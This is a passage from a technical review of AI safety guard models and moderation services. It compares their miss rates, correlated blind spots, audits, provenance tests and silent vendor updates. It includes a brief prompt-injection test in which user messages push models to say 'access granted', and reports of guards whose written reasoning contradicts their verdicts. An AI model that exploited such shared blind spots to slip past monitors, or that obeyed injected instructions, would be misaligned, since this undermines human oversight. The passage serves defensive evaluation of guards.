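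*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* suggests that translating text before the guard checks it might reduce overblocking, but does not test this. A useful test would give guards from several vendors both the original and translated versions of messages written by native speakers, and report the joint miss rate for each arrangement.

### Multilingual training and regional guards

Training a guard on more languages avoids the need to translate live messages. Bansal and Mishra tried this with CREST, a small guard with 0.5 billion parameters. They sorted 100 languages into eight groups by how similarly a multilingual model represents them, then trained CREST on 13 languages from these groups. The aim was for training in Hindi, for instance, to also improve the guard in related languages. They report that CREST beat other guards of similar size overall on 11 low-resource languages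 that were not in its training data.

CREST is built on XLM-RoBERTa, an older type of model than the Qwen and Llama models many guards use, so it could add a different base model to a stack. But its training data is a translation of NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0, which NVIDIA also used for NemoGuard. Adding CREST to NemoGuard would therefore extend coverage to more languages but not to more kinds of harm.

Translation software also remains a shared dependency, though a less visible one. If two makers use the same software to translate their training data, both guards learn its phrasing and may misread slang it never produces. Translated tests, such as CREST's non-English ones, can miss this problem. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports a score of 86.1% on each of two multilingual tests and presents the match as reassuring. The tests use different English sources and translation processes, but neither measures how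 the guard handles messages that people wrote in their own language.

Where a regional guard exists, it is the most promising choice for a second guard from another vendor, because its makers can collect local expressions and hear from local users. BanglaVeilGuard uses a different base model and method from the large makers' guards. It missed 11.5% of the unsafe prompts in its own test, so any pair of guards that included it would have missed at most 11.5% of those prompts.

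To limit false alarms, a deployer could run the regional guard only on messages in its language. But language-detection software may not recognise Bangla written in Latin letters, and messages it misidentifies would never reach the right guard. The deployer should therefore test the whole system, including the language detection, on real messages that native speakers have labelled.

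## Guards that read a written policy and guards with fixed categories

Two guards can differ in how they work as well as in who built them. A fixed-category guard judges text against a list of harms learned in training, while a policy-reading guard judges it against a policy the deployer supplies with each request. Littlewood and Miller's result supports combining different methods, so a deployer might expect the two kinds to miss different inputs.

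### How each kind reaches a verdict

Suppose a school runs a homework helper that may explain and correct but may not write whole essays. A pupil asks it for an 800-word history essay by tomorrow.

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud et al., 2026) describes a recent fixed-category guard from the AI company Reflection. The guard reads the message once and returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each harm category. By default, it flags the message if any score reaches 0.5. It receives no policy and writes no text. It learned what each category means entirely from training on 60,361 records labelled by a panel of language models and 106,978 more scored by a larger model. If none of the 14 categories covers schoolwork, a message about schoolwork will score low on all of them, and a school can't add a fifteenth category without retraining the guard.

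With gpt-oss-safeguard, the school sends its policy and the pupil's message together. The model first writes its reasoning, perhaps that the policy bans complete essays and this pupil wants one, and then gives a verdict. It writes one word at a time, so the verdict can depend on the policy, the message and the reasoning. If the school later allows practice essays, it only has to edit the policy.

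Shieldstral scores a text against a yes-or-no question. It also needs no retraining, but it writes no reasoning. The school could ask whether the message requests a complete piece of schoolwork and add a line about how strict to be. A school with ten separate rules would need ten questions, or one broad question that might not distinguish the rules clearly.

Reading a policy and reasoning in writing are therefore separate abilities, and a guard can have either without the other.

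| | Verdict only | Written reasoning, then verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed categories | Iris Content Guard, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard | ConsisGuard |
| Supplied policy | Shieldstral | gpt-oss-safeguard |

Some guards fall between these types. *YuFeng-XGuard* describes a guard with built-in categories that the deployer can add to or redefine. It gives its verdict in the first word and explains it afterwards only if asked, so the explanation cannot affect the verdict. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) trained a guard that works through the policy in ten internal steps without writing them out, then names the rule that the text breaks. It runs about 11 times as fast as a similar-sized Qwen model that writes out its reasoning.

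### Tests with several policies

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test in which each model judged a text against several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy.

| Multi-policy accuracy | 20B version | 120B version |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, before guard training | 32.1% | 32.5% |
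| gpt-oss-safeguard | 43.6% | 46.3% |

OpenAI's internal guard, Safety Reasoner, did best with 52.2%, while its much larger general model gpt-5-thinking reached 43.2%. All these figures look low because a model has to be right about every policy at once. If a model is right about each policy with probability *a*, and its errors are independent, it will be right about all *K* policies with probability *a*ᴷ. OpenAI doesn't give *K*, but if it were 10, the 120B guard's score of 46.3% would mean it was right about 92.6% of individual policies, compared with 91.9% for gpt-5-thinking. The measure also counts misses and false alarms alike, so it can't be turned into a miss rate. The clearest result is that guard training raised the 120B model's score by about 14 points.

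Mistral AI tested whether guards can tell similar harms apart. For each of 52 narrow categories, a language model wrote one text that fits the category and one that fits a neighbouring category. In one pair, the first text describes physical violence and the second a kidnapping. The guard is asked about physical harm both times and should say yes only to the first, so a guard that reacts to anything harmful will get the second wrong. According to *Shieldstral*, gpt-oss-safeguard 20B had an F1 of 94.1% and Shieldstral 91.3%. The lead is believable because a competitor ran the test.

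Both scores are less impressive than they look, because a guard that flagged every text would also do fairly well. On the validation version of the test, an untrained model that never reported a violation was right 37.8% of the time, so the other 62.2% of the texts must have been violations. Flagging every text would therefore give an F1 of 77%. The main test probably has a similar share of violations.

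### The same image under different policies

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, tested whether guards follow a change of policy. Their benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, has 2,000 items made from 265 images and 28 policies. For instance, one policy allows nudity in medical or educational settings, while a family policy blocks it everywhere.

The Policy Shift Score uses pairs of items that show the same image under two policies, one that allows it and one that blocks it. A model gets credit for a pair only if it judges both items correctly. A model that always gives the same verdict under both policies scores 0%, and random 50/50 guessing scores 25% on average.

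| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 19.6% | 1.6% | 0.3 s |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 3B | 59.2% | 3.2% | 2.1 s |
| ShieldGemma 2, 4B | 36.1% | 4.5% | 0.1 s |
| Qwen3.5, 35B, without reasoning | 48.1% | 18.6% | 0.1 s |
| Qwen3.5, 35B, with reasoning | 52.4% | 29.8% | 13.1 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 45.5% | 1.0 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6% | 50.6% | 6.0 s |
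| PolicyShiftGuard, 7B | 76.9% | 72.1% | 0.2 s |

GuardReasoner-VL writes out its reasoning but hardly ever adjusts its verdict correctly when the policy changes. PolicyShiftGuard, the team's own guard, answers in about five tokens without reasoning and has the highest score. The team trained it on similar pairs, and its accuracy fell from 86% on familiar policies to 70% on new ones. On another group's image benchmark, which comes from *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) and uses five different policies, its F1 was 62%, compared with 30% for Llama Guard 4.

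Reasoning helped the general Qwen model, but Song and colleagues found that PolicyShiftGuard's F1 was 12 points lower when they trained it to reason in writing than when they trained it to answer directly. This suggests that reasoning helps mainly when a model hasn't been trained for the task. Text guards may behave differently.

### A fixed-category guard on its own policy

Ovalle and colleagues compared the two kinds of guard by giving Iris Content Guard's policy, in writing, to models that can read one, including gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral. Iris Content Guard had an F1 of about 89% on both requests and responses, more than 10 points ahead of every other dedicated guard. When each guard could flag at most 5% of safe items, Iris Content Guard caught 93.2% of harmful responses, and Shieldstral was second with 65.7%.

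Reflection ran this test on its own benchmark, with a policy that its guard had learned in training and the other guards saw only in the prompt. The setup is unfair for ranking the guards, but it matches the situation of a deployer whose rules rarely change. OpenAI, which has the opposite commercial interest, similarly reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

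### When reasoning repairs a verdict and when it breaks one

Two unrelated papers from 2026 call their guard AdaGuard. In the first, *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) from the American bank Capital One trained small models to decide, for each policy they receive, whether to reason in writing before giving a verdict. Whenever the guard chose to reason during training, the team also had it judge the same text and policy without reasoning.

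Towards the end of training, in the version built on Google's Gemma 4, reasoning corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of these cases and made a correct one wrong in about 17%, a net gain of six points. In the version built on an NVIDIA model, the figures were 20% and 18%, a net gain of two points. Reasoning therefore changed about two verdicts in five but improved accuracy only slightly. The same model evidently makes quite different mistakes with and without reasoning on cases it treats as hard, although some of the changes are random because its answers vary from one run to the next.

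More reasoning didn't improve gpt-oss-safeguard 20B in the same paper's tests.

| Guard | Average time per text | F1 on new policies |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, low effort | 8.1 s | 86.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, medium effort | 22.1 s | 86.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, high effort | 63.0 s | 77.7% |
| WildGuard | 1.4 s | 77.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 0.8 s | 73.7% |

Kazemi Rad and colleagues don't explain the drop at high effort. Some answers may have hit a length limit before the verdict. The fixed-category guards do fairly well here, probably because the team derived the policies from the categories of public safety datasets. Most texts that break such a policy are also harmful by ordinary standards.

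### How policy-reading guards fail

A guard that reads a written policy can still ignore it. Li and colleagues took texts that broke a rule and deleted only that rule, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard 8B, a guard trained to follow supplied policies, switched to "safe" in only 36% of cases. An ordinary 4B Qwen model did so in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. The test may overstate how well the Qwen model follows the policy, because its F1 under the full policy was only 27%, and a model that labels most texts safe anyway will seem to respond to the deletion. But shuffling the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%, while the reasoning Qwen model's accuracy stayed at about 77%.

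The written reasoning can also contradict the verdict. Wang and colleagues found that some guards identified a request as harmful in their reasoning and then labelled it safe, while others gave reasons to allow a text and then blocked it. The team had a judge model score how well the reasoning applied the policy and how well the verdict followed from the reasoning. F1 was lower on texts with lower scores, so a deployer could use the scores to choose verdicts for human review. Training ConsisGuard on consistent examples reduced both kinds of contradiction. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the supplied policy. The reasoning is therefore useful for finding errors, but it isn't a reliable record of why the guard reached its verdict.

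Guards that follow the same policy may still disagree if its wording is vague. If the school bans "too much help", two guards may allow different amounts, and neither will be clearly wrong. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) recommends testing how changes to the prompt affect a model's judgments before relying on the model.

Long policies may be less of a problem. The second AdaGuard, from China's National University of Defense Technology, judges records of what AI agents did against policies of 1 to 100 rules. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 8B version judged 89.5% of all records correctly, and 88.4% of those where the policy had more than 50 rules. It identified the exact set of broken rules only 77% of the time, which matters if the deployer responds differently to different violations. This guard was trained on long policies,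 so the results may not hold for others. In the same test, YuFeng-XGuard gave no valid verdict on 139 of 1,000 records.

The text a guard reviews can also contain instructions. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make its models say "access granted" when the system instructions forbade it. The 120B guard resisted 73% of the time and the 20B guard 51%, both less often than the models they were made from. The test covered chat rather than moderation, but a guard that reads a policy also receives its rules and the text it reviews in one prompt.

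Reasoning guards are slow and costly to run on every message, so OpenAI sometimes runs its Safety Reasoner in the background while the user sees the answer. They are also hard to adjust. Ovalle and colleagues found that reasoning models' scores cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves few useful thresholds. The general model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash nearly matched Iris Content Guard's F1 on requests, but with false alarms limited to 5%, it caught only 47% of harmful requests, compared with 79% for Iris. This makes such a guard awkward to add to a stack, where thresholds usually have to be stricter.

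### Different misses on a deployer's own rules

No published study seems designed to compare the two kinds of guard input by input. *SafePyramid* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for policy-reading guards, describes systematic testing as largely unexplored even for those guards alone. Some existing results still allow a partial comparison, and the outcome depends on whether a text breaks a rule specific to the deployer or is harmful by ordinary standards.

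Guards that read a written policy and guards with fixed categories clearly miss different inputs when applied to a deployer's own rules, because they perform different tasks. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) reports that Llama Guard 3 and 4 often labelled records of AI agents as safe when the agents had plainly broken a supplied policy. Feng and colleagues gave Qwen3Guard 8B the policies from DynaBench, a test of custom rules, and it caught 6 of 267 violations. AdaGuard 8B, which they built by training the same guard further, caught 200 but wrongly flagged 59 of 276 harmless items. Two guards that share a base model can therefore miss very different inputs if they are trained differently.

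DynaGuard 8B, which reads a written policy, missed 83 of the 267 violations. Qwen3Guard, which has fixed categories, caught only six of the 267, so at least 77 got past both. Adding a policy-reading guard to a fixed-category one therefore helps a great deal with custom rules, but the reverse does almost nothing for them.

### Different misses on ordinary harms

For ordinary harms, the best evidence is Karne's test of four guards on 344 softly worded requests, because one of the four, gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, reads a written policy. The table uses Karne's counts to compare the correlation between misses (φ) in mixed pairs and in pairs of fixed-category guards. The last column gives φ as a share of the highest value possible at the pair's miss rates.

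| Pair | φ | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 + gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.03 | 12% |
| Qwen3Guard + gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.16 | 27% |
| WildGuard + gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.34 | 39% |
| Llama Guard 3 + Qwen3Guard | 0.29 | 69% |
| WildGuard + Qwen3Guard | 0.51 | 78% |
| Llama Guard 3 + WildGuard | 0.23 | 83% |

When two fixed-category guards were paired, the overlap between their misses was closer to the maximum possible, where the weaker guard misses everything the better one does, than to the level expected by chance. The overlap was much smaller when a fixed-category guard was paired with one that reads a written policy. Different base models can't explain the gap, because the three fixed-category guards also come from different model families.

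The gpt-oss-safeguard model's apparent independence from the other three models may not come from reading a policy. It also reasons in writing and is at least 15 times their size, and either difference could change what it misses. Some of the apparent independence may also be noise, since its verdicts varied from run to run.

Qwen3Guard and the second AdaGuard would make a better comparison, because one is a retrained version of the other. Researchers could write Qwen3Guard's categories as a policy for AdaGuard, run both on ordinary harmful text, and count the harmful texts that both miss. Running AdaGuard with its explanation switched off would separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of reading a policy.

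### What the two kinds still share

The two kinds of guard may not be very independent, because they can share base models, teacher models and training data. A base model that doesn't recognise a veiled threat will probably miss it whether the definition of a threat comes from training or from a prompt. Alibaba gives Qwen3-32B as an example of the model that invented policy changes for YuFeng-XGuard's training, and Li and colleagues used the same model to write the reasoning their guard learned from. Capital One used gpt-oss-120b, the base of the larger gpt-oss-safeguard, to grade its guard's reasoning. Iris Content Guard has its own base model, but some of its training text comes from WildGuardMix and NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0, which other guards also use.

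When several guards read the same policy, the policy becomes another source of shared errors. It is like the specification in N-version programming, where Ron and colleagues traced many shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. If the school's policy mentions only "essays", every guard may pass a request for a finished 800-word answer to question three. A shared instruction may also be one reason a second vendor added so little in Yang's study.

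One edit to a shared policy can correct every guard that reads it. The school could instead ask two teachers to write separate policies for two guards, but both teachers can overlook the same case, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. A fixed-category guard doesn't depend on the school's wording. If the policy covers only schoolwork and a pupil writes about self-harm, a guard that follows the policy may pass the message, but a guard with a built-in self-harm category can still flag it.

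## Audits of commercial services and tests of their independence

Customers usually can't inspect a hosted safety service, but anyone with an account can send it labelled texts and record the answers. Three audits published in 2025 did this with several services at once. They cover only hate speech and false alarms, though these services screen for much more.

### Five services on four datasets

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five services between March and August 2024: Amazon Comprehend, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, Google's Natural Language API, and Perspective API, from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. Each cell in the table gives the miss rate followed by the false-alarm rate, both in percent.

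| Service | ToxiGen (implicit hate) | SBIC (implicit hate) | Civil Comments (explicit hate) | HateXplain (explicit hate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52 / 7 | 25 / 13 | 8 / 8 | 20 / 44 |
| OpenAI | 54 / 6 | 53 / 9 | 26 / 17 | 9 / 41 |
| Microsoft | 64 / 16 | 42 / 32 | 28 / 20 | 10 / 61 |
| Google | 36 / 39 | 22 / 50 | 2 / 58 | 4 / 77 |
| Perspective | 75 / 1 | 55 / 22 | 21 / 3 | 21 / 42 |

The paper gives OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen as 33%, but the accuracy and F1 in the same row both imply about 54%, so the table uses 54%.

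Implicit hate speech insults a group without slurs or open hostility. One ToxiGen sentence ties people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin without naming a race. Every service missed a larger share of the hateful texts in each implicit dataset than in either explicit one. On ToxiGen, the miss rates of Microsoft and Perspective add up to 139%, so both services missed at least 39% of the hateful sentences.

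Some of these shared misses are probably labelling errors. Two of the researchers read 1,086 misses from ToxiGen and HateXplain. They judged 7–12% of each service's misses not hateful and were unsure about another 12–18%. As in the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, wrong labels make the services' misses look more alike than they are.

The services also all rely on words that name a group. Hartmann and colleagues compared the scores of sentences that differed only in the group named, such as "Being Jewish is fun" and "Being Christian is fun". In every service, words for gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people raised the average score. A service that depends on group names will tend to flag harmless sentences that contain them and pass hateful ones that don't.

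Some services are much more prone than others to flag neutral sentences that merely mention a group. Such sentences made up 27% of the false alarms that the researchers read for Microsoft, but only 6% for Perspective. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

### Seven systems on the same sentences

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) built 1.3 million sentences by combining 125 groups with hostile, neutral and friendly phrases. They had seven systems score each sentence from 0 to 1: the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and Mistral, Perspective API, and four general models.

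On the 958,500 hateful sentences, the average score ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's endpoint. When the target was "woke people", Mistral's endpoint averaged 0.94 and OpenAI's 0.42. Friendly sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan scored 0.03 with OpenAI and above 0.99 with Mistral. Differing definitions explain part of that last gap, since people also disagree on whether praising Klan members is hate speech.

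Each maker uses its own scale and cut-off. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the results that Mistral's endpoint flags texts scoring above 0.629 and OpenAI's flags those above 0.40. The study's test sentences are artificial and follow a few templates, so it provides little evidence about coded or unusual language.

Mistral's endpoint and its general model, Mistral Large, gave the two highest average scores. High scores are correct for hateful sentences, so this result isn't evidence that the two share mistakes, though it could suggest a common origin. Mistral Large also often refused to score sentences with slurs.

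### False alarms on harmless text

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, studied only false alarms. They tested Perspective, Google, OpenAI, a Claude model with Anthropic's moderation prompt, and Llama Guard, accessed through the hosting company OctoAI. For services that return a verdict, they divided the false-alarm rate on texts about a group by the rate on all texts, so a ratio above 1 means the service wrongly flags texts about that group more often than texts in general.

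On a collection of mostly film and television plots, the highest ratios were 5.1 for OpenAI and 3.0 for Anthropic, both for texts about men, and 2.4 for Llama Guard, for texts about non-Christian religions. Anthropic's ratio means that its model flagged about 25% of the acceptable texts about men, compared with 8% of all acceptable texts. Many of the false alarms were plots with shootings or other violence, so the ratios for men may reflect action films more than the mention of men.

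Texts about non-Christian religions had more false alarms or higher scores in all five services, even after the team adjusted for text length and other characteristics. Google also gave higher scores to texts about Christianity, while Llama Guard and Claude were less likely to flag them. Google's result partly reflects its list of categories, which includes "religion and belief" as a topic, so a high score there can correctly describe a harmless text.

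### How services can disagree and still share blind spots

Two services can disagree often even if one misses every hateful sentence that the other misses. On ToxiGen, Google flagged 65% of hateful sentences and 39% of harmless ones, while Perspective flagged 25% and 1%, so the two services must have disagreed on at least 39% of all the sentences. Perspective could still have missed every hateful sentence that Google missed. In that case, a customer who already used Google's service would catch no additional hateful sentences by adding Perspective.

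Google's service and Perspective are evidently quite different classifiers, even though one company owns both. Two copies of one model with different cut-offs would also produce the pattern above, but they would have the same AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off. In the audit, the AUROC was 65% for Google and 83% for Perspective.

The audits therefore don't contradict each other. Most of the visible disagreement comes from differences in cut-offs, scales and definitions, which affect verdicts on all kinds of text. The services can still share a weakness on one kind of text, such as implicit hate, where they fail in the same direction. A customer who chose two services because they often disagree could end up with many more false alarms and hardly any more protection against coded insults.

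None of the three papers reports how many harmful texts both services in any given pair missed. Proebsting and colleagues come closest, because their data includes labels for 567,581 texts and the results from all five services. Anyone could use it to count these joint misses after choosing a cut-off for the two services that return only scores.

### Looking for unusual mistakes

Counting the texts that both services miss shows whether a second service helps on the texts tested, but not whether the two services run the same or closely related models. If they do, a new attack or a faulty update could affect both.

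Shared mistakes on hard texts are weak evidence that two guards are linked, because hard texts fool unrelated guards too. The chance-corrected agreement measure of Goel and colleagues adjusts for each model's accuracy, but not for the difficulty of each text. Shared mistakes that few other models make are more informative, just as the same odd wrong answer in two exams suggests copying.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, turned this idea into a test for general language models. They collect multiple-choice questions that a known model gets wrong. They keep a question if the model gives the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options and prefers it by a wide margin, and if few unrelated models give that answer. Then they put the questions to the suspect model and count the matching answers. In one example, a version of the known model matched 39 of 40 answers and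 an unrelated model matched 10. On 40 random questions, the same two models matched 32 and 21. Across 770 pairs of models, the test detected 88% of related pairs and wrongly linked 1% of unrelated ones.

A customer could adapt the method to guards. Suppose the customer suspects that a hosted service is a resold copy of an open guard. The first step is to collect 100 harmful texts that the open guard misses every time but that few of ten unrelated guards miss. If *q*ᵢ is the share of unrelated guards that miss text *i*, and the service misses *m* of the texts, then the excess in standard deviations is roughly

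*z* = (*m* − Σ*q*ᵢ) / √(Σ*q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ))

If each of the 100 texts gets past one in ten unrelated guards, an unrelated service should miss about 10 of them, with a standard deviation of 3. Missing 12 is consistent with an unrelated service, but missing 70 is 20 standard deviations above the expected number. The customer should also check the service's miss rate on ordinary texts, because a weak service will miss more texts of every kind. To compare two opaque services, the customer can use the first service's unusual mistakes in place of the open guard's.

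A high count is strong evidence of a common source, but that source could be a shared dataset rather than a shared model. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) warn that their own test can produce such false matches. The test checks whether a model agrees with its suspected parent more than with any of several unrelated models. On more than 600 models, 90–95% of the links it reported were real, and it found 80–90% of all real links. Heavy retraining can hide a link, so the test could miss a guard whose maker heavily retrained the base model after copying it.

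A low count of shared misses doesn't prove that two services use separate models either, because a copy with a stricter cut-off would flag everything the original flags and many of the texts it misses. If thousands of texts produce hundreds of disagreements, and the same service is stricter in nearly all of them, the customer should suspect one model with two cut-offs. Scores make this easier to check, since changing the cut-off doesn't change how the texts rank.

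### Watching for changes on the same day

A customer can also send the same few hundred texts to both services every day and record when the results change. This is worth doing anyway, because vendors can change a hosted model without notice. Each text needs several runs at the start to show how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

Suppose two services each change four times a year, on random days. The chance that they change on the same day at least once in a year is about 4%, and the chance that this happens twice is about one in 2,000. Two shared dates would therefore be good evidence of a link, especially if both services changed their verdicts on the same texts.

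If two services change at the same time, the cause might be a software update by a shared host rather than a shared model. The vendors might also be responding to the same news event, such as a widely reported attack. Services that never change together may still share a model, because one vendor could adopt new versions weeks after the other or keep an old one.

### Statistical tests of whether two services run one model

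Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for customers who want to know whether a company that hosts an open model really serves the original. The customer sends the same prompts to the hosted model and to a trusted copy, about ten times each, and compares the answers character by character. The test then calculates a distance between the two sets of answers:

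distance = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets are as similar as answers from the same set, so the distance is close to zero. In simulations, the test typically detected a compressed or otherwise altered model 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models from nine companies, for less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from Meta's originals.

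The same distance also works for guards, which mostly return labels. *AgentProv* (2026) uses a version for AI agents that choose from a fixed set of options, and counts two answers as similar only if they are the same option for the same prompt. For one text, the distance is the sum of the squared differences between the shares of each label. If one service flags a text in 90% of runs and the other in 60%, the flagged and unflagged shares each differ by 0.3, so the distance is 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.18. Many guards give the same label every time, so the customer should test many texts close to the cut-off instead of running a few texts many times.

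A significant difference shows only that the two services don't behave identically, which isn't enough to establish that they are independent. The test is sensitive enough to detect a brief round of extra training, so a lightly modified copy of an open guard would count as different from the original. One company's version of Llama 3 8B, offered as the same model, was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

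If the test finds no difference, the services may run the same model, or the test may be too weak to tell them apart. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test detected a compressed version of a smaller model less than 20% of the time. The paper also reports large distances between copies of the same model, apparently because the hosts used different software. Identical scores to several decimal places on hundreds of varied texts would be far stronger evidence that the services run the same model than a test that finds no difference.

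Customers who suspect that a service runs a particular open guard can also test this if the service returns generated text, such as an explanation. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the guard, then ranks the service's answer among them by the probability the local copy assigns to each. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally common over many prompts. The test requires the open guard's weights, so it can't compare two closed services.

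### What vendors disclose

A truthful answer from the vendor would reveal more about a service's independence than any of these tests. Hartmann and colleagues recorded what the five services' documents disclosed in 2024.

| Service | Model | Training data | Advice on choosing a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Fine-tuned PaLM 2 | Not disclosed | Left to the customer |
| Amazon | "Proprietary" | Not disclosed | None |
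| Microsoft | "Proprietary" | Not disclosed | None |
| OpenAI | "Proprietary" | Not disclosed | Choose carefully |
| Perspective | Multilingual models based on BERT | Origin discussed | Detailed |

Three of the five services gave no information about their base model, so a customer could not have ruled out a shared one from the documents. Perspective, the most open of the five, is shutting down. OpenAI has since replaced the model behind its endpoint, and Microsoft now sells Azure AI Content Safety. In 2025, Fasching and Lelkes still described the architecture of OpenAI's newer model as undisclosed, but they could identify the model behind Mistral's endpoint as an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. Hosting companies were not much more open. Gao and colleagues tested nine, and only two disclosed techniques that alter a model's answers.

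European law requires some disclosure, but a guard vendor's customers receive little of it. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from very large online platforms, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that this doesn't cover a separate supplier such as Jigsaw. The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them, with exceptions for some open models. A guard vendor may therefore receive details of its base model without having to pass them on.

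Data-protection law is more useful for finding subcontractors. Under Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that handles personal data for a customer needs the customer's authorisation to bring in another company to process it. If users' messages contain personal data, the vendor's list of subcontractors should include any outside host that processes those messages. The list won't include the maker of an open guard that the vendor downloaded and runs itself, or the maker of a teacher model used only in training.

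A customer has to ask the vendor for the rest, and preferably get the answers written into the contract. The questions should cover the exact base model and version, the public datasets in the training data, any model that wrote or filtered labels, the companies that supply or host the model, and how much notice the vendor gives before changing any of these.

Two vendors that name the same base model have a common source, but their guards may still miss different texts. If the base models differ, neither vendor is reselling the other's guard, though both may have trained on the same public data. Some vendors won't be able to answer fully. For instance, a company that builds a guard on OpenAI's gpt-oss can name the base model but can't list the data OpenAI used to train it.

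## Silent updates, shutdowns and outages of hosted services

An audit of a hosted service is valid only while the vendor runs the same model. The vendor can retrain the model, withdraw it or have an outage, and a stack may then perform differently even though the deployer has changed nothing. The best-documented case is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw will close on December 31, 2026.

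### The history of Perspective API

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 as a free service that scores how toxic a text is, from 0 to 1. According to the news site OODA Loop, the New York Times announced that June that the tool would let it open most of its articles to comments by the end of the year. By 2021, Perspective was handling about 500 million requests a day. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter the models' training text.

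Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. It announced some updates in an online group but warned that it couldn't announce them all. Customers couldn't request an earlier version.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, the source of most of the harmful prompts in the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues. The dataset's creators had scored its prompts before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in February 2023, the number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They report a 49% drop, but their counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 from non-toxic to toxic.

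Many of the largest changes were corrections. The old version scored a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, at 0.87, and the new one scored it at 0.01. The new version also gave high scores to some obscene prompts that the old one had passed. A large change in a guard's verdicts therefore isn't necessarily a loss of protection, though these extreme cases don't show that the new version was better overall.

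The updates still made comparisons between models unreliable. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, had scored each model's output with whichever version of Perspective was running when that model was added. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all 37 models in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The main toxicity figure changed for 13 of them, which altered the rank of 24. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd.

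### How its errors reached other systems

Perspective also influenced models that never sent it a request. Hartmann and colleagues report that Google and DeepMind used Perspective to filter flagged text out of the training data for language models. Other researchers used its scores as training labels, and many then used Perspective to evaluate the finished models.

Perspective wrongly flags many harmless posts in African-American English. A company that filters its training text with Perspective removes many of those posts, so its model learns less about the dialect. Grading the model with Perspective won't reveal the problem, because Perspective makes the same mistake when grading. If a second company does the same, its model will have a similar gap, and guards built on the two models could both misjudge the dialect.

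The errors can also run in the opposite direction. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97, so a filter using these scores would tend to remove only the English one.

Hartmann and colleagues base this argument on how companies and researchers say they used Perspective. They didn't measure how much of any model's error comes from Perspective. They also point out that its flaws are unusually well known because Jigsaw published more about its system than its competitors did about theirs.

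Perspective will still have influence after it closes, because its labels and the text filtered with it remain in use. But nobody will be able to check old scores or score new texts in the same way. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. A customer can run a replacement on the same texts to see where the scores differ.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions, so it keeps much of Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, but it covers seven languages instead of 18. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a thread on the support site of the forum software Discourse, users discuss moving to general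 language models such as Gemini, which would replace the classifier but keep Google as the supplier.

### What customers can keep fixed

OpenAI's moderation guide directs customers to "omni-moderation-latest", an alias that OpenAI can point to a newer model at any time. The information sheet for developers also names a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, which should better suit customers who need stable scores.

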